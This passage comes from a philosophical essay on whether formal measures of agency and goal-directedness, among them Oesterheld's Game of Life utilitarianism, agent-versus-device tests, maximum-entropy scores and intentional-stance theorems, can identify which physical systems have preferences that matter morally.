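If c is 1, we could never improve the world by turning scattered cells into a contented agent, and we could improve it by turning any discontented agent into scattered cells. Indifferent structures add nothing to the sum only if c is 0 (or, where there are several constants, if their average is 0). But if c is 0 and the scale has no negative numbers, an agent whose goal fails completely is no worse than scattered cells, so creating any number of such agents wouldn't be bad. To avoid this, we have to score failure below indifference, for example on a scale from −1 to 1.

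The agents' preferences don't determine the right value, because adding 10 to every value of u leaves the ranking of histories unchanged. Zero has no special meaning either. Every history has exactly one structure on each set of cells at each step, so adding the same number to all utility functions, including the constant ones, changes no comparison between histories. What matters is where indifference lies between success and failure. Choosing that point means deciding which lives are worth creating, which the formula doesn't settle.

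### How strong is a preference?

Oesterheld hopes that treating everyone's utility function the same way makes comparisons between individuals fair enough. But the arbitrary scale of utilities affects even a single structure's welfare, because u and 2 × u are both on the list of hypotheses.

If u is a possible utility function for a structure, so is 10^100 × u. A rational chooser would act the same way on either, so the likelihoods are equal. Writing down the multiplier might take 20 extra bits, which makes the second hypothesis about a million times less probable under a simplicity prior. But its values are 10^100 times larger, so it still contributes vastly more than u to the probability-weighted average. Even larger multipliers also have short descriptions, so the average has no finite value. Limiting utilities to a fixed interval, which Oesterheld mentions in a footnote as one possibility,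 prevents this and seems almost necessary with a simplicity prior.

Restricting utility functions to a fixed interval can also hide how strongly agents hold their preferences. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, which Oesterheld's paper cites, Tomasik (2006, last revised 2017) imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris wants only to build domino towers, and Dorothy wants only to prevent them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong, Tomasik thinks it deserves twice the consideration. But if both utility functions run from 0 to 1, they don't show that Dorothy cares more.

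Putting the difference into the probabilities is hard to justify, because the posterior measures how well a structure fits a goal compared with the alternatives. Oesterheld does describe it as the degree to which a utility function is important to a structure, but it is hard to see why a clearer fit should count as greater intensity. A thermostat fits the goal of keeping a room at 22 degrees extremely well, while a person torn between two careers may fit neither goal clearly and care about both a great deal.

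### What would a rational chooser do?

The likelihood is the probability that an approximately rational chooser would pick a structure, so calculating it requires a definition of rationality, and philosophers disagree about what is rational. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always end up rich. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

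Suppose a structure facing Newcomb's problem takes only the closed box, and we ask whether it wants money. Our prior is 0.2 that it does and 0.8 that it is indifferent and tosses a coin. If structures that want money follow evidential decision theory but make mistakes one time in ten, the probability that this one wants money rises to 0.31. If they follow causal decision theory with the same error rate, it falls to 0.05. Predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem are rare, but the example shows that the physical facts and the prior don't determine the answer until we choose a decision theory. Oesterheld acknowledges that completing his likelihood seems to require a solution to this problem.

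Assuming that a structure is only approximately rational also requires us to choose how many mistakes to allow. We have to allow some, because under perfect rationality we would have to explain every blunder by a stranger goal that it served well. But if we allow too many, almost any behaviour fits almost any goal.

Even someone who made all these choices couldn't calculate the result. There are uncountably many possible utility functions. Solomonoff's prior, the simplicity prior Oesterheld has in mind, leaves only countably many by giving zero probability to every function that no program can compute, but the prior itself is also uncomputable. To apply the theory to our own world, we would also need to know the state of every particle.

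Oesterheld offers only an account of what makes an outcome better, which utilitarians often distinguish from the method people should use to make decisions. He recognizes that incomputability still makes the theory harder to judge, even though it was never meant as a practical guide. We normally test an ethical theory by asking whether we can accept what it implies about particular cases, and we can rarely find out what this one implies.

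### Contented empty space

Oesterheld ends by warning that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" could dominate the comparison between histories, and he says that further work might lead to revising or discarding the formalization.

A rough estimate suggests that he was right to worry. Take a ten-by-ten patch of cells that are all OFF. The patch could hold 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) different structures, so an indifferent chooser would hardly ever pick the blank one, while a chooser who wanted the patch to be blank at that step would always pick it. The likelihood therefore favours this goal over indifference by a factor of 2^100. The simplicity prior counts against the goal, but specifying the patch, the step and "all OFF" might take only 40 bits more than describing indifference. That leaves odds of 2^60 to 1, or about 10^18 to 1, that the patch has a preference for being blank, which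 is already satisfied.

The prior does much better with a random scatter of ON and OFF cells. A chooser who wanted exactly that scatter would also be certain to pick it, but describing the scatter takes about 100 extra bits, which cancels the advantage. Oesterheld intended the prior to exclude such tailor-made goals, and it largely does so for irregular structures. It fails for regular ones because their tailor-made goals have short descriptions. In an empty grid, every set of cells is blank, and nearly all of these sets are large enough for this argument to apply. With indifference at 0 and utilities between 0 and 1, an empty universe could then come close to the highest possible score.

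These numbers are rough, and nobody can compute the full sum to check them. Still, another programming language would remove the problem only if "all OFF" needed about as long a description in it as a random scatter, and such a language would be very odd. Ignoring goals that concern only the structure itself would be a more promising repair, but many of our own wishes are about ourselves, and Oesterheld included the step i so that structures could have such wishes.

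Tomasik has a similar worry about real physics, where tiny processes that behave a bit like thermostats might dominate because there are so many of them. He would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds, and suggests that complexity adds moral weight. Oesterheld's formula has no term that gives complexity extra weight. If anything, it favours the thermostat, because its prior favours simple goals and a thermostat's goal is much simpler than a mouse's.

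### Later work

Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018) adapted the method to happiness. He thought that assuming rationality from the outside, as the original method does, works well enough for inferring preferences to "evade immediate and outright refutation", but seems to fail for inferring beliefs. His example is Bob, who knows statistics that put his risk of dying in a car crash next year at 0.01%, but would say 0.0001% because he thinks he is a better driver than most.

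Bob's preferences are also hard to infer. If we assume that he uses his information well, we would infer from his relaxed attitude to driving that he doesn't much mind dying, when in fact he misjudges the risk. Oesterheld suggested that it may be better to ignore most of an organism's physical detail and look at the algorithm it carries out, but he added that interpreting a physical system as carrying out an algorithm is itself difficult.

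Biehl and Virgo's consistency test also examines the inside of the system, but it doesn't need a probability for each goal. To pass, a system must have physical states that we can interpret as beliefs, which it updates on new information and acts on. The blank patch would be a poor candidate because it receives no information and does nothing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise tests whether a system's actions are consistent with trying to achieve some goal. If several interpretations fit, it keeps them all. This avoids Oesterheld's subjective priors, but a utilitarian adding up welfare would still need to know how much weight to give each interpretation.

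The critic niplav (2023) wrote that preference utilitarianism faces an "identification problem", about which physical structures have preferences, and a "location problem", about where in them the preferences are. Oesterheld had attempted the first eight years earlier, but niplav had not seen these problems addressed anywhere. If we go purely by behaviour, niplav argues, every physical system has preferences, and one in equilibrium, such as the blank patch, seems to have satisfied them. niplav also expects strange results from maximizing preference satisfaction instead of just measuring it, because the being that most strongly prefers to exist might be something like a bacterium-sized web of diamond.

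One problem is that every hypothesis in Oesterheld's construction is a utility function, so the only alternative to having a goal is having been picked at random by an indifferent chooser. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill doesn't look like a random pick, and "get to the bottom" is a short goal that fits it well. The construction excludes the obvious explanation, that the stone is heavy and the hill is steep, because it isn't a utility function.

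## Comparing agent and device explanations of behaviour

Oesterheld's construction leaves out explanations of behaviour that don't mention goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds them and compares them with explanations that do. A device explanation is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation attributes a goal to the system and predicts the outputs that would serve it. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent from its behaviour alone.

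### Averaging over rules and goals

Neither side has to rely on a single guess. Orseau and colleagues average over a whole family of devices, in which each device d has a prior weight w_d:

P(outputs | inputs, device) = Σ_d w_d × P(outputs | inputs, d)

They do the same for agents, with a sum over goals. Each family has a prior of one half, so the priors cancel:

P(agent | history) = P(outputs | inputs, agent) / [P(outputs | inputs, agent) + P(outputs | inputs, device)]

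Averaging favours families that make definite predictions, because a family of goals that fits almost any behaviour assigns only a small probability to each particular one.

In the ideal version, devices have a simplicity prior, and goals can have one too. But a language that can describe every device can also describe a planner, so "run this planner on this goal" is itself a device. Its description is longer than the goal's only by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 300 bits, an agent explanation can never beat the devices by more than a factor of 2^300. That limit is large, but the best device would have a goal written into it, which blurs the distinction between agents and devices that the test is meant to draw.

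Orseau and colleagues suggest that devices could also be penalised for the computing time they need. Agents' planning would still carry no penalty, so everything might then look like an agent. The proposed remedy is to square each goal's weight, but observing behaviour can't show whether that is the right correction.

### The stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes this path rather than another, so it is easier to use Newton's laws.

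AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, includes a policy network that picks strong moves directly from the position on the board, without searching ahead. A device description of this network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. The agent explanation therefore does better, even though the network only reacts to the current position. A system can pass this test without planning internally, as long as a goal summarizes its behaviour much more briefly than a rule does.

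The thermostat is the borderline case. We can describe it by a rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Suppose they predict exactly the same switching. If they are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5. If the rule is three bits shorter in the language we happen to use, the probability is 0.11. Observing the thermostat for ten years instead of one night changes neither probability.

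Further observation can help decide between the two explanations only if the rule and the goal predict different behaviour. If the heater broke and the thermostat could also close a window, the goal would predict that it closes the window, and the rule would not. An ordinary thermostat has no second option. People have long disagreed about these cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* recounts that some authors count thermostats as agents, while others think they only behave as if they were.

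The blank patch of cells that caused trouble for Oesterheld is in a similar position. It can now be explained as a device that follows the rule "always stay OFF", which is about as short as "wants to be OFF". The odds are therefore no longer 10^18 to 1 in favour of a preference, but the probability of agency may still be near one half. Equal priors are reasonable for someone examining one puzzling robot, but they would be a terrible choice for someone adding up the welfare of every set of cells, because nearly all of those sets are debris.

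### Agents that make mistakes

Orseau and colleagues assume that agents are epsilon-greedy, meaning that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1 rather than picking one.

Suppose each step allows four moves, only one of which is best. For a given goal, the probability of 20 perfect moves is 1 in 21. If one of the 20 is wrong, the probability falls to 1 in 1,260. A system that moved at random would produce either sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10^12. The wrong move therefore makes the evidence for the goal 60 times weaker, but the goal still explains the moves far better than chance does.

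### A triangle among balloons

In the experiments, the experimenter steers a triangle around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The program then assesses whether the triangle's path looks more like an agent's or a device's. There are only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. The devices react only to their own last move and to what is in the cell in front of them, so there are 24 possible situations and about 2.8 × 10^14 deterministic rules, plus noisy versions of them.

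The scores are negative log likelihoods, −ln P, so a lower score means a better explanation. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the device explanation scores 18.16 and the agent explanation scores 11.31. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, in favour of an agent.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
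| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Heads for magenta, then switches to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10^14 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

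These are toy trajectories, but the results mostly match what an onlooker would say. The odds are harder to interpret because they measure how much evidence of agency we have, not how much of an agent the system is. For example, the clumsy detour gives much stronger evidence of agency than the direct path because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident and the detour is long. If we used the odds as moral weights, we would favour the creatures we had watched longest.

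Another limit of the test is that it cannot return "neither". For the random moves, a model that gives every move a probability of 1/4 scores 138.63 over 100 steps, which is better than both families, but the test still returns a probability of 0.92 for "device".

The result also depends on which goals and rules we include. "Stay away from walls" is not a candidate goal, so the odds of 110 billion to 1 against the wall-follower count only against the hypothesis that it wants a balloon. The devices are also at a disadvantage because they sense only one cell ahead. A moth that always turns towards its brighter side follows a very simple rule, but a device can use this rule only if we let it sense brightness on both sides.

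In the switching case, one plausible assumption about agents changes the verdict from device to agent. Orseau and colleagues added the hypothesis that an agent can change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and got an agent score of 30.30. Without that hypothesis, the agent score is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

### Looking for beliefs inside the machine

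Biehl and Virgo's consistency test requires us to already know how the machine works inside, and it doesn't compare predictions. The "POMDP" in their title stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden, signals give clues about it, and each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state.

An interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states. It has to meet two conditions:

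- When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief is the one that Bayes' theorem requires.
- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action given the assigned belief.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. We interpret m as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose m is 0.5, in which case the machine outputs action 2. According to the interpretation, this action leaves the world in state 1 with a probability of 0.45. The machine then receives signal 1, which has a probability of 0.9 if the world is in state 1 and 0.4 if it is in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of state 1 should be

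0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's rule for this case is 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which has no terms for beliefs or worlds. With m = 0.5 it also gives 0.648. The rule and the theorem give the same results for other values of m too, so the interpretation meets the first condition. For the second, Biehl and Virgo rely on a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978.

A machine can pass the test with false beliefs, as long as they are consistent. The hidden states need not correspond to anything in the machine's surroundings, and the machine never observes the rewards. This seems right for preferences, since a person can want to please a god who doesn't exist. But it also means we can't use the surroundings to choose between interpretations.

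The test is very strict in another way, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and perfectly optimal actions. This excludes the approximate reasoning that real animals presumably do. Orseau and colleagues still count the detouring triangle as an agent, but it could pass Biehl and Virgo's test only if a mistaken belief or a different goal made every step of the detour optimal. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example of what an answer could look like and say that other notions of agency are possible.

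### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) again uses prediction, but to measure how goal-directed a system is rather than to classify it as goal-directed or not. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it pursues that function than by assuming it acts at random.

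In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese, and it can smell which. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. To predict the mouse, they consider every success rate a cheese-seeker could have, and for each rate they take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible (the maximum entropy policy). This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The best-fitting policy succeeds 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

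Doubling a utility function does not change the score, so hugely inflated copies of the same preference cannot distort it as they could Oesterheld's average. The score is also zero if nothing the system does can affect the utility function, so a stone that cannot move scores zero for seeking cheese. Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because we can predict its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this.

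The comparison, though, is with random behaviour rather than with a family of devices. A thermostat that always switches correctly would therefore get the maximum score for keeping the room at its setting, 0.69 for each on-or-off decision, even though it is a borderline case under the other method.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. When they widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, although the policy was still optimal. The score fell because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying.

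Policies that mixed in random moves scored much lower. With a random-move rate of 0.1, the score for the real reward was only 2.4. This is probably because a maximum-entropy policy makes fewer mistakes where they lose more reward, whereas random moves are equally likely everywhere, including beside the cliff. Orseau and colleagues use epsilon-greedy agents, which make mistakes regardless of how much reward they lose, so their method would penalise the same mistakes far less. People do seem more careful near cliffs, which supports the maximum-entropy model, but under either model the score depends heavily on an assumption about mistakes.

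We can also use the measure to search for an unknown goal. In CliffWorld, narrower goals scored higher than the true one. With the goal widened to four squares, the real reward scored 18.9, but the best utility function the search found scored 35.4, apparently because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A preference utilitarian who relied on that function would satisfy the wrong preference, since the agent's reward was the same in all four squares.

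Means and ends are also difficult to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Someone who saves money only to buy a house can therefore look at least as devoted to the money as to the house. This helps us detect agents, because we needn't look far into the future, but it makes the score a poor guide to what would satisfy them.

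### Ability, keys and finer-grained goals

A weak animal may try hard and fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the two behavioural ones above, don't separate a system's goal-directedness from its ability. They define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

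GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a separate measuring test implies that a model could reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by the gain it could have made, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In tests in March and April 2025, most language models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The method accounts for differences in ability, but the experimenters state the goal in the instructions, so it can't be used to find out what goals a system has.

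*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on navigating text grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. These moves are mistakes if reaching the goal square is the only candidate goal, but evidence for a second goal if "collect keys" is also a candidate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to evaluate goal-directedness, and they also examined the model's internal activity.

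*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It behaves the same way in all three cases until somebody changes the cheese, and there are always finer distinctions to test. The calculations also quickly become intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices.

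The argument from intractability is weak, since a quantity can be real even if it is very hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn against concluding that something is absent because an attempt to measure it failed. The point about fit is harder to answer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves that every system with inputs and outputs can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that only a further, arbitrary choice can make such a description meaningful.

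### Inputs and outputs taken as given

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", Biehl and Virgo start with a machine that already has inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues need someone to propose which variables are decisions and which are targets. All three approaches require someone to mark off a system's inputs and outputs first, so none can be used for Oesterheld's task of searching a bare grid for agents until someone has settled where each candidate ends.

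For a glider, we could treat the 24 surrounding cells as inputs and the glider's next shape as the output. Or we could treat a fixed block of nine cells as the system, although the glider soon leaves it. The same frames then produce two different histories, and the tests may give different results.

Even after its boundary is settled, every pattern in the Game of Life has a device explanation that never fails. It consists of Conway's rule, the pattern's starting cells and whatever comes in from outside. For a glider, this explanation is so short that one based on a goal could hardly improve on it. An agent explanation would have a better chance with an enormous pattern that played chess, because the list of starting cells would be very long and "it wants to win" would still be short.

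## The objection that anything can be read as an agent

We can describe any stone, or any pattern in the Game of Life, as perfectly pursuing some goal if we choose the goal to fit. This is the triviality problem. If a definition counts every object as an agent, we can't use it to identify which objects are moral subjects, and if it also lets us attribute any goal to them, we can't use it to work out what would be good for them.

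### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set. If a moth gets zero reward whatever it does, flying to the lamp and flying away are both optimal, as is anything else it might do.

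A simplicity prior makes this worse, since few reward functions are shorter than "always zero". But the zero reward doesn't help us predict behaviour, because every policy does equally well under it. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible, which counts against the zero reward. Oesterheld's method also avoids the problem, because any particular behaviour is improbable for an agent that is indifferent between its options. The zero reward is a problem only if we check whether a goal is consistent with the behaviour without checking how well the goal predicts it.

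We can learn more from agents that usually, but not always, choose the better option, because how often they choose it shows how much better it is for them. In the simplest model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^reward. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the cheese's reward must be ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher than the alternative's. If both rewards were zero, the mouse would choose each option half the time. In longer tasks, many different rewards still fit the same behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

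That result assumes we know what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which turns a reward into actions and contains all of the agent's biases. Suppose Ann always takes the banana. Each of these explanations fits:

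- Ann likes bananas and is good at getting what she likes.
- Ann hates bananas and reliably picks whatever she hates most.
- Ann wants nothing, and her planner produces "take the banana" whatever her reward is.

Any reward fits any behaviour, since we can always pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. Watching Ann choose in more situations doesn't help, because we can extend each explanation to cover them.

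Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse ones. A program that looks for the smallest number is about as long as one that looks for the largest, so turning "likes and succeeds" into "hates and fails" adds a few bits at most, and another programming language might reverse the difference. The explanation on which Ann wants nothing is also close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to produce her behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else.

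A realistic explanation has to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what those people wanted would have to specify how large this bias was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simpler explanations therefore counts against the account most of us would accept.

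The difficulty is serious for a preference utilitarian. One of the simple explanations gives Ann a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so she never makes a mistake and nobody could help her. niplav likewise argues that unless we assume people are somewhat irrational, we can't work out which of their preferences are unfulfilled. Guessing is risky too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever a helper does without knowing the true reward, there is some possible reward for which the helper's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

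They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already. The result concerns only behaviour, so I would not read it as a proof that Ann's preferences are up to us. A neuroscientist could also look at how her brain arrives at the choice, but would still have to decide which brain signals amount to liking and which to dread, and that is another normative assumption.

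### A world that punishes every deviation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a more general result by letting the agent's supposed beliefs vary along with its goal. They pair a system with an imaginary environment that sends it inputs, receives its outputs and sometimes registers a success. The system supposedly believes it is in this environment, and its supposed goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some environment of this kind.

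The construction starts with any deterministic policy, such as a stone's "roll downhill". As long as the system has followed the policy exactly, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step. After a single deviation, it enters what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, where success never occurs.

A stone that always follows the policy fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If it deviates at the first step, it has only that step's chance of success, 0.75. If it deviates at the second, it has two chances, for a probability of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. Every deviation therefore lowers the probability of success. The chance at each step has to be less than 1, because otherwise the first step would guarantee success and policies that differed only after it would be equally good.

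Requiring that a system's supposed beliefs change sensibly as it receives new information does not exclude any such readings. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an imaginary environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for a Bayesian update of that environment. The update has to assume that no success has occurred yet, because the system's later actions matter only in that case.

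Random behaviour is the exception, because a random policy is never the only optimal one. Its probability of success is an average over several other policies, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. This is little help in the Game of Life, which is deterministic.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that agents' behaviour has some special feature we could test for. That seems right if being an agent only means being optimal for something. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well goals and rules predict behaviour. The stone's goal does badly in that comparison because its imaginary environment contains the stone's entire rule plus instructions for punishing deviations. If the rule takes 500 bits and the instructions take 50, a simplicity prior favours the plain rule over the goal by 2^50 to 1.

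Dennett's *Real Patterns* supports the same reply. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Take a row of 1,000 cells that alternate between ON and OFF, except for ten errors. Listing every cell takes 1,000 bits, but "alternating, except at these ten places" takes little more than 100, because locating each error takes about ten bits. Similarly, "it wants to win at Go" makes the description much shorter, but "it believes that any deviation would ruin it" doesn't shorten it at all.

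Compression doesn't always select a single description. One person may use a very short description of the row and accept many errors, while another may use a longer one with fewer errors. Dennett thought both could be describing real patterns, and there might be no further fact about which was right. So his test may leave several sensible goals even after it rules out the absurd ones.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* concedes that its framework can't rank the readings it permits, and suggests that limits on a system's abilities might help. Such limits can make random behaviour uniquely optimal. For example, a forgetful driver needs the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never turns off, she misses both. Her best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. The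 theorem therefore depends on which policies we take to be possible, though this doesn't yet distinguish drivers from stones.

### The broken thermostat

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues for a similar conclusion without a theorem. It defines an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

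One of the paper's examples is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. The paper uses it only to discuss goals, but we can check it against all four conditions. Suppose the thermostat always sends the boiler the same signal, and the boiler uses its own sensor to heat the room to 20 degrees.

| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
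| Boundary | Thermostat and boiler together, which heat a cold room and stop when it is warm | The thermostat alone, which sends one signal forever |
| Source of action | Our only variables are the signal and the room's temperature, so the signal starts with the thermostat | We add a variable for the knock that jammed the thermostat, so the signal starts with the knock |
| Goal | Any result that the system reliably produces | Only a goal that predicts more than a plain rule does |
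| Adaptivity | Any change of output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs |

These choices are less free than they look. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, it doesn't count as adaptive even by the generous standard, because the output never changes. To count it as an agent, we have to include the boiler, which gives us a different object, one with a working sensor. The paper acknowledges that the boundary may seem unlike the other choices because it selects which system we are asking about. Two people who draw different boundaries may not be disagreeing.

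An intact thermostat is a better example of frame-dependence. It changes its output when the room cools, so it is adaptive by the generous standard. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it isn't adaptive by the strict one. Both people are talking about the same object and know the same facts about it.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They look instead at how a system processes information internally. But this approach still depends partly on modelling choices. They list classical on/off thermostats among systems without a memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, among systems with internal states. The difference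 may be that the bang-bang model includes a gap between the temperatures for switching on and off, so the thermostat has to store which way it last switched.

The objection also fails to distinguish frames from opinions. A passenger on a train has a speed of zero relative to her seat and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame but not on anyone's point of view, and someone who puts it at 50 relative to the track is wrong. Likewise, it is an objective fact that the intact thermostat meets the generous standard and fails the strict one. Kagan and colleagues can fairly say that physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and that nobody has worked out such rules for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves even the mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

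### Rocks, walls and computations

Oesterheld suggested looking at the algorithm that an organism carries out. But Shagrir reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. If so, looking at algorithms may not distinguish a stone from Ann's brain.

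Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, as the sun warms it. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. With a long enough list of definitions, we can do the same for any sequence of states, including the states of a program that plays chess or models a brain.

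John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar. He was arguing against the view that the mind is a program and the brain its hardware, as he also did in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). If such claims were true, they would undermine an ethics based on algorithms, because every rock would carry out the algorithms of both satisfied and frustrated agents, and nothing we did could change the balance between them.

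Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows that we need an account of when a physical system implements a computation. A 2009 blog post with the same title summarizes his reply as two objections: Putnam's states are unnatural because they join unrelated physical states with "or", and the rock doesn't satisfy the right kind of "if… then" statements.

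The second and more important objection is that, to implement an automaton, a system must not only pass through the right states once but also be such that, if it had been in another state or received another input, it would have moved to the state the rule requires. Consider an automaton with ten ON/OFF parts and one ON/OFF input. It has 1,024 states and two possible inputs for each, so its rule covers 2,048 cases. A run of 20 steps uses at most 20 of them. Putnam's definitions guarantee only the cases used in the run. If the rock had been a little warmer at the third step, the definitions would not cover what came next.

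Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. If two systems go through the same sequence, it is hard to see how events that never happened could make one of them conscious and the other not. Whether or not this argument works for consciousness, it has much less force when applied to agency. A chess player wants to win partly in the sense that she would have moved her queen if her opponent had attacked it. A film of her game shows every move she made, but it isn't trying to win, because it could not have responded to a different move by her opponent.

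Chalmers's condition rules out the rock, but Shagrir argues that a single system can still implement several automata at once, which is awkward if those automata would have different minds. For example, suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and three voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count medium as OFF, the gate computes AND, because the output is ON only when both inputs are. If we count medium as ON, it computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so we can't choose between them by asking what the gate would have done given different inputs.

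### If we choose the frame, do we choose who matters?

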